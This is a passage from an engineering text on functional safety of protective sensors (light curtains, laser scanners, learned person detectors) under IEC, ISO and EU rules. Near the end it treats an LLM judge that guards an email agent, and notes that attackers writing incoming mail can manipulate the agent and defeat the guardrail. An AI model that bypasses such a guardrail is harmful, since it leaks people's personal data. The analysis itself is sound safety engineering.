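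A laboratory confirms this with a real cylinder at least 150 millimetres long. It moves the cylinder slowly across the beams at 45° and 90°, near each post and midway between them. It then repeats the test at speeds up to 1.6 metres per second, and holds the cylinder still at each critical position the optical analysis found. The output has to switch off and stay off while the cylinder is in the zone. The laboratory doesn't need to test a sample of hands, because anything opaque and wide enough blocks a beam, including a bare hand, a glove or a broom handle.

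### Lamps, mirrors and dirt

A receiver could respond to a bright lamp as if it were the beam that a hand has blocked. The laboratory therefore shines incandescent and fluorescent light into the receivers at two strengths. At 1,500 lux, the curtain must keep working normally. At 3,000 lux, with the posts as badly aligned as the curtain will tolerate, it may stop the press needlessly but must still detect the cylinder. Further tests use a flashing beacon and, for types 3 and 4, the emitters of a second curtain of the same design.

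A beam could also bounce off a shiny surface, pass around the hand and reach the receiver. To limit this risk, IEC restricts the angle over which emitters and receivers may work. At a range of 3 metres, the limit is 2.5° for type 4 and 5° for type 2, so only a reflective surface within 131 millimetres of the beam for type 4, or 262 millimetres for type 2, can cause this problem. For designs that don't rely on this simple geometry, the laboratory blocks the direct path with the cylinder, places a mirror at the edge of the permitted area, and checks that the output still switches off.

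Some light curtains have emitters and receivers in the same post and a reflector opposite. Reflective clothing could return the light as the reflector does, so the test cylinders for these curtains have surfaces of high-visibility material, polished metal and matt white.

Dirt on a lens is less of a worry, because it weakens the beam just as an object would. A dirty enough curtain stops the press, which interrupts production but injures nobody. The manufacturer can make the safety claim without estimating how often this happens.

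The IEC's general rule is that the detection capability must hold under every combination of the specified conditions, including the limits of alignment. An electrical fault that causes a miss only in bad conditions still counts as a single fault, and the curtain has to respond to it as one.

### How far the curtain must be from the press

A curtain that detects every hand is still useless if the hand reaches the press before it stops. ISO 13855 sets the distance between them. Its current edition dates from 2024 and, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024), replaces that of 2010. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula:

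*S* = (*K* × *T*) + DDS + *Z*.

*K* is the speed of approach, 2,000 millimetres per second for hands and arms and 1,600 for walking. *T* is the time from when the beam is interrupted to when the machine stops. An engineer can calculate it from the response time of the electronics, the stopping time of the machine and a tolerance, or measure it ten times and take the longest result. DDS allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it responds, and *Z* allows for factors such as measurement error and fading brakes.

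For a curtain with a detection capability *d* of up to 40 millimetres, the reach allowance is 8(*d* − 14) millimetres. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula in the older edition's notation. The new edition extends the range, and *3D detection zone* (DGUV, 2026), a guide from the German accident insurers, gives an allowance of 12(*d* − 40) + 208 millimetres for capabilities between 40 and 55 millimetres. Both formulas give 208 millimetres when *d* is 40.

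Suppose the curtain and its controller respond in 40 milliseconds, the press takes another 100 to stop, and the engineer adds 10 for tolerance. *T* is then 0.15 seconds, and a hand moves 300 millimetres in that time. If the application needs no supplement *Z*, the distances are as follows.

| Detection capability | Reach allowance | Required distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 mm | 0 mm | 300 mm |
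| 30 mm | 128 mm | 428 mm |
| 40 mm | 208 mm | 500 mm |

The distance in the last row would come to 508 millimetres. When the result is above 500, the standard permits recalculating it with the walking speed, which gives 448, but it also sets a minimum of 500, so the required distance is 500 millimetres. A worn brake can increase the distance as much as a coarse curtain. If the press takes 50 milliseconds longer to stop, the distance for the 14-millimetre curtain rises from 300 to 400 millimetres.

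The allowance can jump when a sensor is too coarse to detect a particular part of the body. DGUV gives the example of a robot that stops in 0.3 seconds and has a three-dimensional detection zone around it. A sensor with a detection capability of 55 millimetres can detect an upper arm, so the allowance covers only the forearm and hand, and the zone must extend 973 millimetres from the hazard. At 70 millimetres, the sensor can't reliably detect an arm, so the allowance must cover the whole outstretched arm, and the distance rises to 1,450 millimetres.

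For moving machines, Pilz adds a term for the distance the hazard itself travels. The warehouse vehicle needs 2.5 seconds and 3 metres to stop. At the standard walking speed, a person covers 4 metres in that time, so the detection zone must reach at least 7 metres ahead, plus the allowances. The earlier estimate of 6.75 metres was based on a slightly slower walking speed.

### The failure rate of the hardware

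A failure in the electronics is safe if it switches the output off, which stops the press, and dangerous if it leaves the output on when something has broken a beam. Built-in tests detect some of the dangerous failures and switch the output off. The share they detect is the diagnostic coverage, and the rate of dangerous undetected failures is λ.

Suppose a single-channel sensor fails four times in a million hours. Half of these failures are dangerous, and the built-in tests detect 90% of the dangerous ones. The rate of dangerous undetected failures is then 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one every 570 years.

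Such a fault stays hidden until somebody carries out a proof test, a periodic check meant to reveal what the built-in tests don't. If the sensor works perfectly after each proof test, the probability that it has since failed rises from zero to about λ*T* just before the next, where *T* is now the interval between tests. The average over the interval is half of that:

PFDavg ≈ λ*T*/2.

With yearly tests, *T* is 8,760 hours, and PFDavg is 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760/2, or about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴. With a test every three years, it would be 2.6 × 10⁻³.

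This calculation assumes that the proof test finds every fault. If the test misses one fault in ten, the missed faults accumulate for as long as the sensor is in service. Over 20 years they contribute about 1.8 × 10⁻³ to PFDavg, bringing it to 2.5 × 10⁻³ despite the yearly tests, so the quality of the test can matter more than its frequency.

For the basic check of a light curtain, SICK's *Important information* (2020), a sheet that accompanies one of its curtains, instructs an authorised person to pass an opaque rod through the field. The rod's diameter matches the curtain's resolution. The person also checks that nobody has removed a mechanical guard and opened another way in.

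PFDavg would suit a curtain across a rear opening that someone enters less than once a year. PFH is the relevant figure for the front of the press, where operators reach in all day. A single channel's PFH is roughly λ, and two channels that check each other have a much lower PFH. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency-stop system in which cross-checks and monitoring detect at least 99% of dangerous failures. The stop button contributes 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, the controller 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, and the pair of contactors that cut the power 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ is well within the limit for SIL 3.

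### What a low rate cannot buy

The single-channel sensor's PFDavg of 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ falls in the SIL 3 band, but its maker couldn't sell it as a SIL 3 sensor on that figure alone. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also sets architectural constraints, which depend on the number of channels and on the safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are safe or detected. Here, 2 of the 4 failures per million hours are safe and the tests detect another 1.8, so the fraction is 95%. For complex electronics, a single channel with a fraction between 90% and 99% can support at most SIL 2. To reach SIL 3, the manufacturer needs a second channel or better diagnostics.

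The constraint applies even to a sensor that meets the numerical target, because failure data are often uncertain. Without it, a designer could use an optimistic failure rate to justify leaving out redundancy.

Systematic capability is a grade from 1 to 4 for how well a sensor's development process guards against design mistakes. A sensor graded 2 can't support a SIL 3 function on its own, however reliable its components are.

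The safety manual then lists for the buyer the conditions under which these claims hold. For a light curtain, the IEC requires the supplier to state the highest speed at which an object will still trigger it and how far the object must penetrate the field. The supplier should also give the size of an object that the curtain will never detect, and must warn about light known to interfere, such as flashes from welding or stroboscopes.

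The manual also matters when the user changes the settings. Some curtains let a user mask some of the beams so that a fixed part of the machine can protrude through the field. IEC permits this only with a key, password or tool, and requires the outputs to stay off during the change. If the new setting makes the curtain coarser, the engineer has to recalculate its distance from the press, since it may now be too close. The certificate covers the sensor as the manual describes it, so an installer who ignores the manual can't rely on the rating.

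### When stopping is not safe

A press can run only while its light curtain sends it a signal. A power cut, a broken wire or a fault that the built-in tests detect removes the signal and stops the press. The email agent's guardrail can work the same way if each message needs explicit clearance before it is sent, so that a crash or timeout in the classifier blocks the message. An unsent message stays unsent without further action, just as a vehicle stays put if its brakes engage when the power fails.

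Walking robots don't have such a state. Ding and colleagues put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side, a safety controller and a wireless link for the stop command. Established methods could evaluate this equipment up to the point where the command reached the robot. In the Siemens system, two contactors would then cut the power. But a walking robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

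The robot must instead come to a balanced standstill and keep balancing, which requires working motors, sensors and control software. Stopping too abruptly can make it fall. If one foot is in the air when the command arrives, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still. Nobody has established a failure rate for this process, so there is no established failure rate for the whole safety function, even though the curtain and controller are conventional.

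The uncertainty also affects the separation distance. Ding and colleagues measured mechanical stopping times of 0.3 to 1 second and put the worst total response time at about 1.1 seconds, which appears to include the measured wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the link fails altogether, the robot stops only after a timeout of up to 192 milliseconds, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds. A person walking towards the robot covers another 245 millimetres in the extra time.

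In twelve trials, three for each of four ways of interrupting communication, the robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and never toppled. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to show that the failure rate is anywhere near as low as that of a pair of contactors. If an engineer adds a learned trigger to such a robot, the safety chain has two parts whose failure rates are unknown, and more frequent false alarms would cause more frequent risky stops.

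### The safety laser scanner

A safety laser scanner can travel with a vehicle, unlike a light curtain, which needs a post on each side. The scanner sends out near-infrared light and locates objects from the light they scatter back. If an object is inside a zone that the engineer has defined, the scanner switches off its output.

The scanner is less naturally safe than the curtain, which stops the press when light fails to arrive. A scanner stops the vehicle only when it receives reflected light, so very dark clothing or a dirty window could make an occupied aisle look empty. The scanner part of the IEC series therefore specifies a minimum reflectivity for materials as well as a minimum object size, which may vary with distance. Its tests expose the scanner to lamps, bright backgrounds, reflections that arrive by several paths, and a second scanner of the same design. Scanners also monitor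 their own windows for dirt, and some check that they still detect a fixed boundary, such as a wall, at its known distance.

Distance measurements scatter a little, so even a scanner with no faults detects an object only with some probability. IEC devotes an annex to how position accuracy affects the probability of detection. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. An object 50 millimetres inside the zone will then seem to be outside it in about three of every ten million measurements. The manufacturer can make such errors as rare as necessary by adding a margin to the zone, which makes the vehicle stop slightly earlier.

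The annex also covers scanners that respond only if several measurements agree. This helps them ignore brief disturbances but makes them more likely to miss an object. If each measurement independently misses an object with probability 10⁻³, a scanner that needs three detections out of three fails on about 3 in 1,000 sets of three measurements. To compensate, the maker has to make each measurement more reliable or allow time for more attempts.

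The scanner standard applies to minimum object sizes from 30 to 200 millimetres. It excludes outdoor use and whatever is needed for complex classification of the detected object. IEC (2022), a specification for camera-based protective devices that use their own illumination, also excludes complex classification. Such a camera may contain a great deal of software, but its task is to detect that an object is present.

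### Why a perfect computer can miss a person

A scanner on the warehouse vehicle stops it for a person, a pallet or an empty box in its path. A neural network can tell these apart, so the vehicle needn't stop for everything. But for each kind of object the network is allowed to ignore, it could mistake a person for that object and fail to stop the vehicle. The curtain and scanner avoid this error because they don't classify objects.

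The network's computer can still earn a conventional hardware rating. Suppose the camera and computer fail dangerously once in a hundred million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour), and the network misses one person in 10,000. With ten encounters an hour and no broken parts, the network leaves a person unprotected once every thousand hours, 100,000 times the hardware failure rate.

A self-test would not reveal these missed detections either. A light curtain can test itself by briefly switching off an emitter and checking that the receiver registers darkness. The correct result is known in advance, and the test uses the same physical effect that detects a hand. A computer can likewise run the network on a stored image and compare the output with the expected one. This would expose a corrupted memory or a faulty processor, but not whether the network has missed a person now in the aisle, because the computer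 has no correct answer for the live image. Running the same network on two computers doesn't help, since both will miss the same person and their outputs will match.

In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, an article from German occupational safety bodies, Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021) say that the usual division between random hardware faults and systematic software faults does not hold for most machine learning methods.

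Software can be complex and still be assessable by established methods. The article gives the example of a program that merges images from three optical sensors into a three-dimensional picture of a danger zone and stops the machine if any object enters. Engineers can specify what counts as an intrusion and check the code against that specification, but they have no comparable specification of what every person looks like in an image.

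Conventional sensors also miss people, but their gaps are easier to find. According to DGUV, if the lower edge of a detection zone is more than 200 millimetres above the floor, the designer has to consider whether someone could crawl underneath. The designer can measure that gap and close it with a rail. A network might miss a crouching person in a grey coat beside a grey pallet, and the designer couldn't find that gap by studying a drawing of the warehouse.

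### Sensors whose detection varies with the surroundings

IEC TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019) is the relevant specification for sensors that do classify. Its scope includes protecting people by distinguishing them from other objects, and Morikawa and Matsubara took their formula for a permitted miss probability from it. In the general part of IEC 61496, IEC directs manufacturers to this specification if no part of the IEC 61496 series covers their technology or if the series lacks a necessary provision.

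The specification separates a sensor's detection capability from the dependability of that capability. A camera system may be able to detect a person at 7 metres, but fog, low sun or dust can change how dependably it does so. IEC therefore defines environmental influences and tests for indoor and outdoor use. The results help determine which of six performance classes, A to F, the sensor receives. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, the permitted probability of an unacceptable output ranges from 2.4 × 10⁻³ in class A to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ in class F.

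These classes correspond to existing SILs and performance levels. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the specification avoids linking the classes to the types in IEC 61496, to prevent misuse. A "class D" camera is therefore not equivalent to any type of light curtain.

A sensor can meet its limit on missed detections on average but far exceed it in some conditions. Suppose a sensor misses one person in 100 million in clear air but one in 100,000 in dust, and the warehouse is dusty 2% of the time. If people appear equally often in both conditions, the average miss probability is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, just inside the class D limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. In dust, however, the miss probability is 40 times that limit. The engineer can exclude dust from the stated limits of use, which protects the manufacturer, but the exclusion protects people in the warehouse only if somebody stops the vehicle when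 dust appears.

If an integrator combines several sensors, IEC has separate provisions for the combination's limits of use, detection capability, dependability, performance class and response time. This makes sense because adding a radar to a camera may help in fog but also delay the response. A companion part from 2023 gives guidance on algorithms for sensor makers and for integrators who derive decisions from the measurements. It also covers how surrounding objects interfere with detection, which matters in an aisle full of shelves and pallets.

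The specification doesn't address arguments from past use, so a fleet's good record can't by itself earn a performance class. The draft that would turn the specification into a full standard emphasizes systematic capability and, according to EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, counts detection capability as part of it. Under that draft, a sensor that can't reliably detect a person would have a design flaw that lower component failure rates couldn't fix.

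### Sensors certified in 2026

Manufacturers are still gaining certificates for new ways of detecting objects. In June 2026, Begg (2026) reported in *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* on a sensor that uses sound instead of light. The sensor is for mobile robots and industrial automation (Automation World, *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation*, 2026). Ultrasonic sensors locate objects from their echoes, which doesn't in itself require a trained model or any recognition of people, so the announcement isn't evidence that an assessor has accepted learned person detection as a safety function.

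An engineer can settle this for any sensor by checking the certificate, its technical report and the safety manual for the exact safety function, the standards the assessor applied, and the objects and conditions for which the manufacturer claims detection. If the function is "switch off when any object above a stated size enters the zone", a network that labels some of those objects as people may run on the same device without being part of the certified function. The general part of IEC 61496 excludes functions unrelated to protecting people, and gives the use of sensor data for navigation as an example. If a vehicle keeps driving because such a network has labelled an object "pallet", the sensor's certificate doesn't cover that decision.

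## What the standards allow when the sensor is a learned model

Light curtains and laser scanners detect objects without classifying them. For a trained network that does classify them, the closest thing to official guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements for a supplier to meet. Its drafting committee notes that mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI and that some forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, for instance, recommends against AI-based fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

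### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 sorts AI by technology class and by usage level. The class depends on whether engineers have methods that can make the technology safe enough. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. For class III, they cannot identify such requirements and methods.

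A learned component can still be in class I if engineers can check what it has learned. Suppose a program uses test drives to fit a formula for the vehicle's stopping distance, with one coefficient multiplying the speed and another multiplying its square. With a half-second delay and braking at 1 metre per second squared, both should be near 0.5. An engineer can see at once that a speed coefficient of 0.2 is wrong. A person detector has millions of coefficients, and none has a meaning an engineer could check this way.

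A single component can also contain elements of different classes. The software libraries that do a network's arithmetic are ordinary code and belong in class I, while the network itself is more likely to belong in class II or III.

The usage level depends on what the AI does.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the warehouse vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | Network that decides whether to brake for a person |
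| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | Network that warns maintenance staff of a dirty lens |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Tool that writes the braking controller's code |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Tool that helps design the dirty-lens warning |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Route planner that changes how often the vehicle meets people |
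| D | Works outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Pallet counter on an isolated computer |

TR 5469 then combines the two.

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements suited to the level | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

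A footnote restricts levels A1 to C to AI that has finished learning before it enters service. A detector that retrained itself every night on the day's images would be limited to level D, where it could not stop the vehicle.

### Classifying the vehicle's detector

The network's usage level is A1 because its output determines whether the controller brakes. TR 5469 allows level C for AI that adds some risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. A manufacturer that counts on the network for part of the required risk reduction can't call it level C, even if a laser scanner also stops the vehicle. In the earlier calculation, the scanner caught only 99% of the people the network missed, and the vehicle met its target only because the network caught nearly everyone first.

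The class is harder to settle. It can't be class I, and an example in an annex to TR 5469 suggests class II. In the example, a driverless platform carries materials around a warehouse and stops if something is too close. A network turns camera images into a depth image, and ordinary software uses that to build a three-dimensional view. The annex puts the network at level A1 and in class II. It gives the same level and class to a car's camera network that has to recognise pedestrians.

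The warehouse example is of limited help with person detectors, because its depth network measures how far away surfaces are. An engineer can test that against the kind of requirement a light curtain has to meet, such as detecting any object above a stated size. A person detector also needs a specification of what people look like. The annex's car example includes this problem as a question, "How to specify pedestrian appearance in an image?" The answers cover the amount and variety of data, the treatment of partly hidden objects and the labelling rules. In one illustration, two people label every image independently and a third labels a random 10%.

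These methods are sensible, but the annex does not show that they achieve any particular failure rate, even though the definition of class II requires them to achieve the necessary risk reduction. If that requirement means anything, the class must depend on the target failure rate, so the same network could be in different classes in two warehouses. In a warehouse with no scanner or fences, the network may miss at most 7 people in 100 million. An assessor could reasonably conclude that no known method can demonstrate this, which would make the network class III. In a warehouse with the scanner and the fences, the limit is 3.5 in 100,000, and class II is defensible.

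### What class II involves

For class II technology, TR 5469 divides the work into acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. At each stage, the engineer lists the properties the system should have, chooses methods for achieving them, and sets criteria for accepting the result. One property in the warehouse example is verifiability, which requires the engineer to define a correct output, state the range of inputs to test, and decide in advance when testing will end. The annex suggests measuring performance on pixels, images, sequences, and whole data sets. Performance on sequences matters most for the vehicle, because the vehicle's target applies to a whole encounter with a person.

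The test data should follow from the hazard analysis. Every dangerous scenario needs examples that vary in ways that might affect the network. Suppose the engineer varies posture, clothing, lighting and background, with five values for each. There are 625 combinations, which may be too many to stage. For applications with moderate demands, TR 5469 describes pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. Here, 25 well-chosen scenes are enough. For high demands, it mentions stricter rules, such as covering every set of three values, which takes at least 125 scenes. A crouching person in a grey coat beside a grey pallet combines three values, so a pairwise set might leave that scene out, but a three-way set must include it.

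Coverage shows that the engineer has tested the right kinds of cases, but estimating a failure rate requires statistics. Even then, TR 5469 states that "no hard upper bound for error rate is obtained". Testing gives a confidence interval on the maximum error for a given input distribution, or mix of inputs. This result applies in service only if the inputs there are similar enough to the test data.

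If a network misses nobody in 100,000 encounters filmed in summer, that is good evidence of a low miss rate in summer. The summer result would still be correct if the network missed one person in fifty in winter, which could happen because people wear hooded coats. A light curtain's maker can make a stronger claim than this from geometry alone.

TR 5469 also suggests including rare but severe events in the data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This gives the engineer more evidence about them, but it distorts the overall miss rate. Suppose people lying on the floor account for one encounter in 10,000 but one test case in ten, and the network misses 5% of them but detects everyone else. Its miss rate is 0.5% in the test and 0.0005% in service. An engineer who quotes either rate has to state which mix of cases it refers to.

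### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 is due in early 2027, and until then the 2010 edition remains in force. Voting on the new edition's general requirements closed on 13 November 2026, according to the project record for IEC 61508-1, and voting on the software part closed the same day.

The new edition adopts the three classes as "software technology classes". Under IEC's draft of Part 1, the standard applies to class I software without further conditions, and to class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification for AI. The draft provides no way to apply the standard to class III software, so a designer who uses a class III network has to make sure the safety function does not depend on it.

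A note in the draft allows the SIL concept to apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer running a person detector, even though nobody has shown that the detector can find people. Under another note, only a complete safety function can have a final SIL, so an engineer who reads that a neural network "is SIL 2" should ask which complete function the claim refers to.

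The draft software part is less clear. Its scope names all three classes, but the sentence is too garbled to tell which requirements apply to classes II and III, so an assessor should rely on Part 1 instead. The software part also has an annex on "data driven systems", but IEC's headings for it concern systems with configurable parameters, not trained networks. IEC describes the AI change in Part 1 as a clarification of scope, with references to guidance elsewhere. The detailed rules for a learned trigger will have to come from TS 22440.

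That specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, has three parts. ISO and IEC registered Part 1 (requirements) and Part 2 (guidance) as new projects on 6 May 2024. The working group was still developing the specification when it met in Sydney in October 2025. Part 3 (examples) then reached the committee draft stage, at which national bodies can still ask for technical changes. The comment period for that draft closed on 11 April 2026. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body, users should apply Part 1 alongside the relevant functional safety standards. The class II route is incomplete without Part 1, so anyone planning to take it should first check whether Part 1 has been published.

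In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), Kindermann, the head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk. At some point, an engineer might instead have to explain why they left out AI that would have prevented an accident.

### Whether AI needs its own integrity level

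A safety integrity level (SIL) sets both a permitted failure rate and how rigorous development must be. Both are hard to apply to a trained network, because its failure rate depends on its surroundings and many of the prescribed development practices are meant for code that people write. This has led to a dispute over whether AI needs its own integrity scale.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that many machine learning models are statistical models, so their errors have probabilities. They say an assessor should examine the statistical model in addition to the usual assessment. Part of the existing SIL's allowance for dangerous random failures should then cover the model's errors, so the existing scale is enough on their view. The vehicle's target already does this by reserving 7 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for detection.

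Diemert, Millet and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*. They combine the SIL with a measure of the AI task's complexity, based on how varied its inputs are and how far its outputs are from being predetermined. The resulting "AI-SIL" determines the development and verification methods. A network that reads one pressure gauge and a network that interprets camera images might both serve SIL 2 functions, but the second would need more demanding methods.

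One objection to Braband and Schäbe's approach is that it treats misses like random hardware failures, although a network may miss the same worker every day. The approach also requires someone to measure the miss rate, and Carrone's doubts about software apply here too. Allocating 7 × 10⁻⁷ to the network isn't evidence that the network stays within that limit.

Ladkin (2022), in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, thought that the drafters of TR 5469 had misunderstood the problem, and pointed to work by a Cambridge group around Ross Anderson. The group showed that training on the same data in a different order can produce networks that behave differently. A measured miss rate therefore applies only to the network it was measured on, and a manufacturer that retrains the network has to measure again, even if the data haven't changed. Prescribing a process doesn't solve this either, because two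 teams could follow it exactly and end up with networks that miss different people.

Braband and Schäbe seem to be right that the scale does not need to change. The harm from hitting a person is the same whether a network or a relay caused it, and so is the tolerable rate. Diemert and colleagues are right that a camera network needs methods that the software tables don't contain, but an assessor can require those methods without creating another level. Nobody has shown that a given grade of rigour produces a given miss rate, and an AI-SIL would have the same drawback. TR 5469 and the draft of IEC 61508-1 both keep the existing concepts and call for additional requirements in class II, without creating a separate scale.

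Kindermann reports a related disagreement about how strictly to regulate AI that provides less risk reduction than SIL 1. Some engineers favor only light regulation, but Kindermann would still ask developers for managed requirements, version control and solid proof that the concept works. This is because Kindermann has seen people put data into a system and cheer when it behaved nicely.

### Harm without a fault

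The crash in Tempe happened without any reported sensor or system fault. ISO 21448 (2022), the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) in road vehicles, covers hazards of this kind, which arise from inadequate specifications, performance limits or foreseeable misuse. Uber's specification was inadequate because it didn't provide for people crossing outside crosswalks. An example of a performance limit is a camera that can't pick out a person against low sun.

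The standard calls a circumstance that exposes such a weakness a triggering condition. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They improve the system or restrict where it operates to address the known hazardous scenarios. They then test in varied conditions to find hazardous scenarios nobody has thought of, until they can argue that the remaining risk meets a criterion they chose in advance. In the warehouse, a person crouching behind a pallet would be a known hazardous scenario. Testing might reveal that the network also misses someone carrying a large mirror, which reflects the empty aisle.

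*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists the standard's annex on machine learning among the main documents on AI safety, along with several for particular industries. The list also includes ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024). This is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard. It covers both the faults that ISO 26262 addresses and the performance limits that ISO 21448 addresses. One clause explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems, and others set requirements for architecture, development and data.

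The combination is useful to an engineer who uses a neural network to detect people on camera. A corrupted memory chip, a mistake in the training code and poor generalisation to fog can each leave a person undetected, so the engineer needs to consider them together. A warehouse truck is not a road vehicle, so its manufacturer can use the methods but cannot claim conformity. Neither document sets a permitted miss rate for a network, so the manufacturer still has to derive one from the hazard.

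### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its Annex I lists products for which the manufacturer must involve an independent assessor, known as a notified body, even if it has followed every relevant standard. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machinery with such systems built in, but the requirement then applies only to those systems. The notified body can examine the design, approve the manufacturer's full quality system or verify each unit.

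The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A narrow reading excludes the vehicle's network because it stops changing before sale, while a broad reading includes it because its behaviour evolved through training. The broad reading fits the regulation's purpose better, since the recitals justify the duty by features such as opacity and dependence on data, which a frozen network shares. The narrow reading would be particularly odd alongside TR 5469, which does not accept AI that keeps learning if it is used at the levels where it could stop a vehicle.

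A company that sells the detector separately gains little from the narrow reading, because another part of the annex lists protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these devices themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The IEC 61496 parts for scanners and cameras exclude complex classification, so the maker of a learned detector would struggle to find such a standard. The narrow reading matters more to a manufacturer that builds the detector into its own truck, because the annex does not list driverless trucks as such. That manufacturer would be wise to ask a notified body before choosing self-assessment.

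The regulation also requires that machinery with self-evolving behaviour not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Its software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must provide for keeping the data for a year. For the vehicle, these records could be valuable evidence of encounters in which the network detected a person late.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. These systems must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare accuracy figures in the instructions, but the Act doesn't set a minimum. A safety component generally counts as high-risk if a product law listed in the Act requires a third party to assess the product, so its classification can also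 depend on what "self-evolving" means.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). It postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act divides product laws into those where its high-risk duties apply directly and those where AI requirements come only through the product law itself. The original text put machinery in the first group. A truck manufacturer would need to check which group the amended text puts machinery in before planning around the 2028 date.

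### The email agent's judge

None of these standards was written for a classifier that checks the content of a language model's output. TR 5469 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment, so sending a customer's passport number to a stranger is not in itself harm under that definition. The draft of IEC 61508-1 also excludes a system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own with less than SIL 1 integrity, and the company's limit of one leak a year is too lenient to require SIL 1.

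The company can still use the classification as an analogy. Suppose a second language model, the judge, reads each email and decides whether it contains personal data. The guardrail blocks or sends the email accordingly, so the judge is at level A1. Having a human reviewer make the final decision on every blocked email only helps with false alarms. When the judge misses a violation, the email goes out without anybody seeing it, so the judge has made that decision alone.

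For ordinary mail, the company has a reasonable case for class II. It can write labelling rules for personal data, have two people label each test email and measure how often the judge misses. To support its target of one miss in 36,500, it would need to test the judge on a little over 100,000 violating emails without a single miss, which is expensive but possible. The rules would still be open to dispute, because whether "the new hire in the Leeds office" identifies someone depends on who reads it.

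The case is much weaker if an attacker can write some of the agent's incoming mail and so influence what it drafts. TR 5469 reviews defences against deliberately misleading inputs and notes that several have failed in some circumstances. The company can't rely on IEC 61508 for this either, because functional safety standards largely leave malicious acts to security standards. Since the company can't choose who writes to its agent, class III is the safer classification.

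TR 5469's restriction on learning in service assumes that the developer controls when the model changes. A company that rents its classifier from a model provider may not have that control. If the provider replaces the model without notice, the company's test results are for a classifier it no longer uses. The company therefore needs a fixed version and has to repeat the tests before it accepts a new one.

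The AI Act does not list checking office email for personal data as a high-risk use, although it does list screening job applicants. EU data protection law applies in either case and requires security measures appropriate to the risk, but it does not specify a miss rate. The company can tell its customers which tests it ran and what the results were.

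## Choosing a design that asks less of the classifier

Showing that the warehouse vehicle's network can meet its target as the only detector would be very hard, so it is usually easier to change the design so that less depends on the network. The best change is to replace the learned condition with one that ordinary code can check exactly. If that is impractical, the engineer can make the system wait for positive evidence that an action is safe, or limit the harm a miss can do. Adding more detectors is the last option to consider, because the benefit depends on how often they miss the same thing, which is hard to find out.

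### Use a condition that code can check exactly

The vehicle's rule can protect people without distinguishing them from other objects. If a safety laser scanner stops the vehicle for any object in its zone, braking no longer depends on whether the network detects a person. But the vehicle will also stop for pallets and empty boxes.

How often this happens depends on the size of the zone, which depends on the speed. At 2 metres per second, with the delay and brakes assumed earlier, the zone must reach 7 metres ahead, plus allowances. At 1 metre per second, the vehicle stops within 1 metre in 1.5 seconds. A person walks 2.4 metres in that time, so 3.4 metres is enough. The controller can allow full speed only when nothing is within 7 metres, and half speed when nothing is within 3.4 metres. This rule uses only distance and speed, so an engineer can buy rated sensors for both and keep the network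 for other tasks, such as counting pallets.

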